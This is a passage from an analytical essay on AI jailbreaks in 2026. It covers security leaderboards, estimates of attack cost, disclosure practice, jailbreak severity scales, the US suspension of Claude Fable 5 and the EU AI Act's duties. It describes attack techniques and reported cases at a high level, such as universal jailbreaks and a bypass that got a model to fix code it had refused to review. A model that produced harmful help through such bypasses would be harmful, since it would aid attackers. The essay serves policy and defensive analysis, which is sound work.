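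The total number of jailbreaks is less informative than it looks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the organisation's press release, credits Grok 4.5 with 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks, which is the sum of the random and expert-guided ones. Many may be variations on a few ideas, and a developer could block dozens of them by fixing one weakness. The paper therefore discounts near-duplicates in its more detailed estimate of what an attacker would have to spend:

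cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

The attempts per attack include a confirmation test of 103 tries, because an attacker who wants a reliable jailbreak has to check that it keeps working. For cyber requests to Grok 4.5, this method gives a cost of $206. An attacker who skipped the cheap first stage and ran the full test on every candidate would pay $954. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 for the same model and domain, presumably a simpler average of the money spent per jailbreak found. All these figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They are useful for ranking models, since the order stayed the same under every setting the team tried, but they are poor estimates of what a real attack would cost.

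The announcement also claims that $58 was enough for an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. The paper does not support this, because it counts attacks that work in only one domain and found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

Stronger filtering or errors by the judge could explain that biology result. The judge missed a third of the genuine successes in biology. If those errors were spread evenly across attacks, even an attack that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. But the same judge recorded ten universal biology jailbreaks on the earlier Grok 4.3, so attacks could reach the threshold. The service also rejected more than 80% of the plain biology requests to Grok 4.5 before the model answered, compared with fewer than 40% in every other domain. Stronger filtering is probably the main reason, though the judge's errors may have hidden some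 successes.

FAR.AI uses the same attacks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets usable help in the five domains. A failure is more informative than a pass, because it means that a model is vulnerable to attacks that other developers already know how to stop. Timm and colleagues do not treat a pass as proof of security. They recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering inputs and outputs, and testing techniques in combination. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

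### The limits of finding nothing

A test that finds no jailbreaks can still put an upper limit on how common they are. If a share p of all possible attacks works, the chance that 1,000 random attacks all fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. So if all 1,000 fail, a tester can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of such attacks work. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

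That 0.3% limit still allows up to 300,000 working jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million combinations. It also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way from the same pool, so it doesn't cover techniques that FAR.AI left out or attackers who learn from each refusal. It doesn't apply to the 500 expert-guided attacks either, because a person chose them and they are not a random sample of what experts could devise.

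The $14,200 in the table comes from the same rule. Timm and colleagues report the same figure for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where random search also found nothing. The figure mostly reflects how long FAR.AI searched, since a longer search without a success would have produced a higher number. It cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, or by how much.

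FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target, such as GCG, because searching separately against each model would have cost too much at this scale. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, acknowledges in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the leaderboard is not the hardest possible test. Adaptive attacks are the most likely to succeed against well-defended models, so their absence matters most for the two models with perfect scores.

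### The UK institute's results on GPT-5.6 Sol

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found at least one universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in every round of testing GPT-5.6 Sol before launch, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's summary of OpenAI's safety report on the model. Some of the jailbreaks took only hours to develop. They kept working during long tasks in which the model used tools to find vulnerabilities and write exploits, and they did not seem to make it less capable. OpenAI says it reproduced the reported attacks and took measures against them.

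This account comes from the developer. AISI, a government body, does not sell the test, but it works with OpenAI and Anthropic under voluntary arrangements. As of late November 2026, AISI's blog had no post about GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards. Outsiders therefore cannot check how many people worked on the attacks, what access they had or which requests they used.

AISI's and FAR.AI's results are compatible, because one working attack proves that a universal jailbreak exists, while 1,500 failures show only that such attacks are rare or absent among the kinds FAR.AI tried. AISI's researchers could also study the target and change their approach. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues list this method among the adaptive attacks they excluded.

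The two organisations also tested different uses of the model. FAR.AI sent chat messages, sometimes with scripted follow-ups, and scored the replies. AISI's jailbreaks had to keep working while the model carried out a long task with tools. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work with leading developers, Xander Davies calls a jailbreak "universal" only if it consistently helps a user through a harmful process requiring many interactions. FAR.AI's definition requires success on 75% of separate requests, which does not test whether a model would help someone complete the whole process.

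Changes to the safeguards may explain part of the difference. AISI tested before launch, while FAR.AI tested the public service in the week of 13 July 2026, after OpenAI had responded to AISI's reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. But fixing a reported attack may not stop the next one, and AISI found new universal jailbreaks in each round.

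AISI and FAR.AI had also reached different results on GPT-5.5. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. Because the results differed in the same way on both models, the search method seems to explain the difference better than the timing of fixes does.

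Developers also search for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI reports that its automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a data-centre chip. This is a serious effort, but computing time alone does not measure how good the search was, since AISI's researchers sometimes needed only hours to find a jailbreak.

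Any such result also needs a test date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which tracks how models respond to biology requests, reports that scores change from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that companies are adjusting their models' safeguards. A buyer who relies on a July test in November may be using a model with the same name but different safeguards.

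### The resilience gap

MLCommons compares a system's answers to harmful requests with and without a jailbreak, has the same judges score both, and reports the difference:

resilience gap = acceptable answers without attack (%) − acceptable answers under attack (%)

A plain attack success rate also counts requests that the system would answer without a jailbreak. In the poetry experiment by Bisconti and colleagues, the attack success rate was 35 percentage points higher for verse than for prose.

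But a system with a small gap can still be unsafe. Suppose one system falls from 99% acceptable answers to 89% under attack, and another falls from 60% to 55%. The second system's gap is half as large, yet 45% of its answers under attack are unacceptable, compared with 11% for the first. A buyer needs to know both the gap and the rate of acceptable answers without an attack.

The measure is also limited because MLCommons uses jailbreaks that are already public and widely shared. A developer can reduce its gap by blocking those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness. FAR.AI tried to avoid this problem by adapting its techniques. However, a fixed set of public attacks makes it easier to repeat the test and compare results over time. MLCommons intends the results partly as audit records for companies that follow management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.

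### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in late 2026, tests many more models than FAR.AI's leaderboard does. Its chemical and biological misuse benchmarks cover 54 models and include both single-message and multi-turn jailbreaks. The main figure is the chance that a safeguard breaks within one attempt. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, that chance was 5.7% on chemical requests and 6.2% on biological ones. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, it was 1.4% on chemical requests.

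Those rates look low because they measure single attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 44% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon's chemical safeguards and about 13% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra's. Real attempts are not fully independent, so these figures are only rough illustrations. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, reports that the tracker shows chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure.

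A 5.7% break rate on Gray Swan's tracker cannot be compared with FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks, because Gray Swan measures how often an attempt works and FAR.AI counts the attacks that work on most requests. A model could have a moderate break rate but no universal jailbreak if different attacks each worked on a few requests. It could also have a low break rate and one universal jailbreak that very few attackers find.

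Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the requests are realistic or the scoring is fair, and have to trust a company that sells protection against the problems it measures. In a press release, Gray Swan (2026) announced $40 million in new investment and listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its users, so it also has commercial ties to developers in the field it ranks. The company says that it funds the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 further benchmarks with Nvidia, whose open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL nevertheless had the worst result on the tracker's prompt-injection test.

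## When a jailbreak counts as a security vulnerability

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. If anyone could get around Fable 5's safeguards at will, releasing it would amount to releasing Mythos 5 to everyone.

The same reasoning supports treating jailbreaks in general as a security matter. A developer relies on a safeguard to keep a risk at a level it considers acceptable. People who want to defeat the safeguard can study it, try again after each failure and share what works, so it has to work under attack as well as on ordinary traffic. If they defeat it, a security control has failed, even if that control consists of trained behaviour instead of conventional code.

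Security differs from other safety engineering because it involves opponents. A bridge designer can work from the average frequency of floods, because a weak pillar doesn't make floods more likely. An attacker looks for weaknesses, and one who finds a single wording that jailbreaks a model can use it repeatedly and share it.

The argument applies only to safeguards that somebody relies on to control a serious risk. Getting an assistant to swear may embarrass its developer, but probably nobody was relying on the rule against swearing to prevent serious harm. Strictly speaking, the vulnerability is the gap in the safeguard, and the jailbreak exploits it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written for security practitioners, draws the same parallel.

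### Authorised users, missing patches and public information

A security engineer might argue that a jailbreak is not a break-in, because the user has a valid account, types into the box provided and takes no one's data. Several companies make the same distinction. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. These programmes cover problems such as stolen company data, access to other people's accounts and faulty logins.

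An account does not authorise its holder to do everything the system can do. An employee who logs in with her own password and finds a way to read payroll records she isn't permitted to see has exploited a vulnerability. Engineers call this privilege escalation. Security also covers attacks that steal no data, such as overloading a website until it stops working, and NIST's list of attackers' goals includes enabling misuse.

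The comparison with the payroll is weaker in borderline cases. A model has no list of permissions to look up, so it is sometimes unclear whether the user has crossed a limit the developer meant to enforce.

Kumari reports that Microsoft judges an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. This suits a company that connects a model to its own files and tools. A model's developer also has to consider what users do with the answers elsewhere, since malware written in a chat window does its damage on someone else's computer.

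Another objection is that a jailbreak often has no clean patch. Software companies can usually fix a vulnerability by updating the faulty code, whereas a developer who blocks one jailbreak may leave many variations open. Google does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because, it says, fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. Anthropic's response to the Fable 5 bypass gives them some support, since it had a classifier against the reported technique within three weeks, though false positives increased.

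Even where Google is right, a problem without a patch is still a security problem. Companies cannot prevent every employee from being fooled by a fraudulent email, so they filter messages and limit what a stolen password can open. A weakness may need a more urgent response because it will take a long time to fix. The objection is stronger against the usual disclosure rules, under which researchers keep a flaw secret until the company has fixed it and then publish the details. If the fix covers only the reported technique, the details may help attackers find another.

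A jailbreak is a safeguard failure even when the attacker could have got the same output from an ordinary search or a rival's model. The hardest objection to calling such a case a vulnerability is that it adds little or nothing to the danger. This is a good reason not to treat every jailbreak as an emergency, but the same technique might produce something more dangerous next time. A security team therefore needs to determine both whether a control failed and how much the attacker gained.

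Information can also be publicly available but hard to use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with troubleshooting weapons and designing explosive devices. Some of that information may well be in manuals, but a reader cannot ask a manual follow-up questions. The reports do not establish how much the models helped, and a fair assessment would have to compare what these people could do with the models to what they could have done without them.

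### Reporting a jailbreak

Since 1988, security researchers have been able to report software flaws to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC informs the affected companies, gives them a limited time to work on fixes, and then publishes an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

In April 2025, CERT/CC published an advisory that treated two jailbreaks as vulnerabilities, although it described them as low severity on their own. The jailbreaks worked on chatbots from several developers. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI systems directly to CERT/CC. Its usefulness depends on whether developers respond to the reports.

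Most jailbreaks are still reported only to the developer, if at all. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report them. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must be admitted to the programme, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept scoring rules that the company does not publish. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. It is unclear whether participants in either programme may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

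Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 much more openly than weapons jailbreaks. Anyone can submit one through HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies, but Anthropic does not pay them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the contrast to outside pressure, since Anthropic opened this channel after the US government forced Fable 5 offline. Weapons jailbreaks also warrant more secrecy because nobody can take back a dangerous answer. That could justify permanently withholding the prompts and answers, but hardly the fact that a jailbreak existed.

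Researchers who report jailbreaks to other companies may get no substantive reply. Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Google's products let users mark an answer as unsafe but give them no place to describe the method that produced it. Companies may also have a legal reason to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a known risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

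They propose keeping prompts and harmful answers confidential, but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers. Their longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them by one standard, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long fixes take. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which might gain work from such a system, but the complaint about silence is well documented, at least in Barton-Cooper's own case.

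Developers already share some information with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in June 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to its *Publications* page. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want its members to use the agreement heavily and to publish how much they use it.

### Two scales for severity

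A company that receives many reports has to decide which to deal with first. For ordinary software it can use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. An early equivalent for jailbreaks comes from 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for generative AI. In 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, the score is

10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of vendors affected, M is the share of models affected, R is the share of test topics to which the technique can be adapted, and F is the fidelity of the answers. A jailbreak that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three topics and has an average fidelity of 80% scores 6.95. The formula does not measure what the attacker gains over existing tools, so a jailbreak with the maximum value for all four terms would score 10 even if every answer were already public.

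Two later scales, both limited to cyber attacks, make that gain the most important factor. Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains the forum's scoring. The table compares the two scales.

| | Anthropic's draft | The forum's version 1.0 |
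|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gains | Capability gain: 0 for nothing beyond existing tools, 4 for expert-level output or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | Capability gain: 0 for nothing beyond existing models and tools, 3 for attacks about as capable as the model's without safeguards |
| How widely it works | Breadth: 0 if it works on only one vulnerability, higher for more targets and types of attack | Capability scope: 0 for one action or target, 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber operation |
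| How easily an attacker can use it | Ease of weaponization: higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with language models | Ease of deployment: 0 if a skilled person has to steer it, 3 if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| How easily an attacker can obtain it | Discoverability: 0 if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, full marks if it is public | Ease of discovery: 0 if it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure, 3 if anyone can look it up |
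| Final rating | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical |

The forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and discovery under likelihood. Both scales add up the four scores, but they treat capability gain differently from the other three factors. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores zero for capability gain and is rated CJS-0, even if everyone knows about it and any novice can use it for every kind of attack. In the forum's version, capability gain sets the minimum and maximum for the other scores.

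The special rule makes mathematical sense. Anthropic describes its levels as logarithmic in spirit, with each several times more serious than the one below. If the overall risk is roughly the product of the four factors, adding their logarithms gives the logarithm of that product:

log(gain × breadth × ease × discoverability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

If the gain is zero, the product is zero, however large the other factors are. With a simple sum of points, full marks on the other three axes would still produce a high total. Ending the scoring when the gain is zero corrects this error.

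Under Anthropic's draft, the sum of the scores is a minimum rating, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it if, for example, the jailbreak has exposed a new critical flaw in widely used software, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak can be combined with other open jailbreaks. This gives limited protection against a developer that wants to play down a finding, because a developer that scores its own model can give a low score for capability gain at the start.

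Capability gain is also the hardest factor to score. Anthropic asks whether the output helps experts as well as novices, and lowers the score if an expert has to pick the few useful results from many bad ones. This is a reasonable way to identify the most advanced attacks, but it may underrate a tool that gives thousands of novices a skill experts already have. Such a tool could do a great deal of damage even if each user gains only modestly.

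The forum assigns its top score, 3, by comparing the jailbroken model with the same model without safeguards. A jailbreak of a weak model could remove every restriction and still offer nothing beyond existing tools, so it would fit the descriptions of both 3 and 0. Presumably the 0 takes priority, since the forum regards a jailbreak without any gain as outside the purpose of the rating. It does not regard such a jailbreak as harmless, and wants companies to handle it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings.

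Neither scale has a separate score for how long a jailbreak keeps working in a conversation or task. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes one, called depth. A jailbreak might work for a single answer, for a conversation, or while the model carries out a long task with tools. The difference matters for cyber attacks because they often take many steps.

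The forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime. Tom's Hardware found version 1.0 strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, but had no confirmation that Anthropic helped write it. Anthropic seems likely to have had some influence, because it said in June that it was developing its scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all members of the forum.

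### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a rating can change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs used to record events. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it. Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw then, so the capability gain would have been high. An attacker could have used the flaw to attack a huge number of servers whose owners did not know they were at risk.

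If someone jailbreaks a model today and the model finds Log4Shell, every scanner on the market can do the same. The jailbreak adds no capability, so it is rated CJS-0. Unpatched servers are still in danger, but the jailbreak does not add to that danger. The rating has fallen because public tools have improved. A jailbreak that nobody has fixed can drop from critical to informational this way, so any rating needs a date.

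The moving baseline can also give developers a poor incentive. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaking any similar model adds less danger, because attackers can already use the first company's model. That is correct for a single jailbreak. But if each developer points to the weakest product on the market, attackers as a group could become much more capable while the individual ratings stay low, so a regulator would have to track the baseline as well.

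The outcome also depends on whether assessors rate the particular output or the technique behind it. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, an already known flaw, has produced nothing new, but the same technique might later find an unknown one. This distinction was important in the dispute over Fable 5.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, it received a US government order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

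The government has not published the order, and Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The trigger was the Amazon researchers' report that Fable 5 would fix code it had refused to review for security problems. According to CyberScoop, the report alarmed the Trump administration.

CNAS gave a fuller account of the administration's side on 26 June. It reported that officials had heard of jailbreaks by researchers at Amazon and several other companies, which apparently produced information useful for cyber attacks. The Commerce Department issued its order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. The administration described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner". But Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and said officials had given it only verbal evidence.

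The government never explained its reasoning publicly, but there is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5 was available to a great many people, and its safeguards were the main thing separating it from a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Attackers could use a serious bypass while the two sides argued over the evidence, whereas suspending the model over a minor one would deprive customers of it for a few weeks. But the same reasoning would justify suspending a model after almost any credible report, and every current model probably has some jailbreak. Anthropic objected at the time that this standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers.

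Anthropic's defence was based on capability gain. In its account of 30 June, Anthropic reported that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave that task to eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, Amazon's findings would have zero capability gain and be rated CJS-0 on the scale Anthropic later published.

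Anthropic is the only source for these tests and for the conclusion that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Katie Moussouris, who also saw no real bypass, had examined the findings at Anthropic's invitation. Tom's Hardware reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests models, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. But the claim that CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong" comes from Anthropic's post.

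Anthropic's case also has two gaps. Its statement of 12 June described a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, but did not mention the exploit code. Anthropic itself lists exploit development among the high-risk cyber uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block. By that standard, the bypass went beyond the safety margin in at least one case, even if much weaker models could have written the same code.

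The larger gap in Anthropic's comparison is that it covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, which turned out to be easy ones, and not what the technique might have found in other code. If asking Fable 5 to fix a program also worked on code with flaws that only Mythos 5 could find, the technique would have given attackers what Anthropic was trying to withhold. Anthropic says this did not happen, but it does not describe testing the technique on harder code. Officials who saw only that a simple request got past the safeguards had some reason to worry about this.

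The legal basis for the order is uncertain too. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. Among other powers, the act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used these letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. It had not placed these models under export controls before, and an order covering all foreign nationals worldwide was unprecedented.

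If the department did use this power, the power was a poor fit for the problem. The known dispute was about software flaws, and the government has not explained any link to weapons of mass destruction. Nationality is also a poor guide to who might misuse a model, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order an escalation and says AI companies need to consider whether they can check their users' nationality. A company that could check might have kept Fable 5 available to Americans.

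Just Security also notes that nobody has explained why the government acted only against Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, which led some observers to suspect the government was targeting it. The public record neither confirms nor rules this out.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks negotiating with the government and training the new classifier. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks, and let them test the fixes independently. It also set up a round-the-clock team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one already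 being used to cripple a power grid, it will start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms the severity.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law and based on technical facts. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency run a standing process for jailbreaks. The agencies would reproduce each reported attack, try variations and test it on other companies' models before rating it. The response could range from a patch to identity checks or, in the worst cases, withdrawing public access. Such tests could have shown what Amazon's technique did on harder code. But testing would have taken time, and officials would still have had to decide whether to keep Fable 5 online in the meantime.

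## What the EU AI Act asks of providers of the most capable models

The US government responded to the Fable 5 jailbreak with an export-control order whose legal basis is still uncertain. The EU has a dedicated AI law. Its *Article 55*, reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, imposes four duties on providers of the most capable models. The article does not contain the word "jailbreak", but any of the four duties can apply when a model is jailbroken.

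| Duty under Article 55(1) | How it applies to jailbreaks | Where the Code of Practice adds detail |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Evaluate the model, including documented adversarial testing | Testers have to try to defeat the safeguards | Measure 3.2, Appendix 3 |
| (b) Assess and mitigate systemic risks | A safeguard that fails too easily does not mitigate the risk | Commitments 2 to 5 |
| (c) Track, document and report serious incidents | Applies if a jailbreak contributes to serious harm | Commitment 9 |
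| (d) Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Recital 115 mentions the circumvention of safety measures here | Commitment 6 |

The law comes closest to naming jailbreaks in its preamble. *Recital 115*, in the European Commission's online edition, lists "circumvention of safety measures" among the things providers should consider when they protect a model against malicious use or attacks. The phrase describes a jailbreak well, but a recital only helps courts interpret the articles and creates no duty. The protections recital 115 suggests, such as securing model weights and controlling physical access, would do little to stop a customer from jailbreaking the model with a prompt.

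Article 55(1)(b) is a firmer basis for treating jailbreaking as a risk to be controlled. It covers systemic risks that come from a model's use, including misuse. If a provider relies on a safeguard to reduce such a risk, a prompt that gets past it brings the risk back.

### Which models the rules cover

Article 55 applies only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common rule of thumb for language models is

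training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

By this rule, training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. With half as many parameters, the model would fall below it. The European Commission can also designate other models, and says its criteria include tested capabilities, the number of users and access to tools.

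The presumption does not depend on how easily users can jailbreak a model, so a small model with hardly any safeguards may stay outside Article 55 while a well-defended large one falls under it. This is partly reasonable, since an attacker gains little from jailbreaking a weak model. But compute is a crude measure of danger, and a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

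A company based outside the EU has the same duties if it places its model on the EU market. Releasing a model's weights under an open licence does not remove these duties, as the news site Arab48 explains in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Someone who fine-tunes another company's model takes on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

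The definition of systemic risk also limits which jailbreaks matter. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Code names four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions
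- loss of human control over a model.

Article 55 therefore does not cover a prompt that makes a chatbot swear. It probably does not cover a jailbreak that yields only what weaker public models already provide. Such a jailbreak would also rank at the bottom of Anthropic's severity scale.

### What the Code adds

Independent experts drafted the Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Its chapter on models with systemic risk, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*, mentions jailbreaking in two places.

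Measure 5.1 is the first to mention jailbreaking. It requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which includes jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks. The safeguards it suggests include filtering training data, monitoring prompts and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The company chooses which to use, but has to take into account how it releases the model. For instance, a company that publishes the weights cannot rely on a classifier that any user could remove.

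Jailbreaking comes up again in Appendix 3.3, which covers testing whether the safeguards work. The more a company relies on its safeguards to keep a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it has to test them. Fable 5, which differs from Mythos 5 mainly in its safeguards, would need very thorough tests.

Testers must also be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the attackers in the company's own risk scenarios. A company that expects skilled criminals is unlikely to meet this standard by trying a list of public prompts. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must take part too, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

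The company then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For each of the four named dangers, it defines tiers of risk based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier higher than the model has reached. It has to justify how these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and it has to leave a safety margin for errors and for the possibility that someone will circumvent the safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company has to improve the safeguards and assess the risk again, and if necessary restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market.

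The company puts all of this in a Model Report, which it normally submits by the time the model reaches the market to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. It also has to describe the limits of its safeguards and compare the risk with them in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. That comparison is especially useful for judging jailbreaks because it shows how much danger the safeguards are meant to prevent.

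A company must update the report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The public may see only a summary, with details removed if they would help attackers.

The Code also gives some protection to outside testers. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and may not delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. These terms are much more generous than the confidentiality agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic attach to their bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks. But they apply to evaluators whom the company has selected, so they do not help anyone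 else who finds a jailbreak.

### Jailbreaks and stolen models

Recital 115 treats the circumvention of safety measures, which includes jailbreaking, as a cybersecurity matter, but the Code mostly deals with it under Commitment 5, on safety. Commitment 6, on security, covers unauthorised access, unauthorised releases and theft. Its measures include encrypting the model's weights, limiting which employees can access them, and checking the backgrounds of people who could copy them.

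A company could do all of this perfectly and still sell a model that anyone can jailbreak with one sentence. Making a model resistant to jailbreaks also doesn't protect it from a thief who copies the weights, because the thief can fine-tune the refusals away.

Commitment 6 also has an exemption that Commitment 5 lacks. A provider does not have to follow Commitment 6 if its model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it. Under Commitment 5, a provider cannot ignore jailbreaks just because a stronger open model exists, although that model may affect how much risk a jailbreak adds.

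The Code's arrangement seems more practical than the recital's, since preventing theft and resisting hostile prompts call for different skills and tests. But it does not settle what "cybersecurity" means in Article 55(1)(d). The Commission could still use recital 115 to argue that a company with very weak safeguards has violated the cybersecurity duty as well.

### When a jailbreak leads to a serious incident

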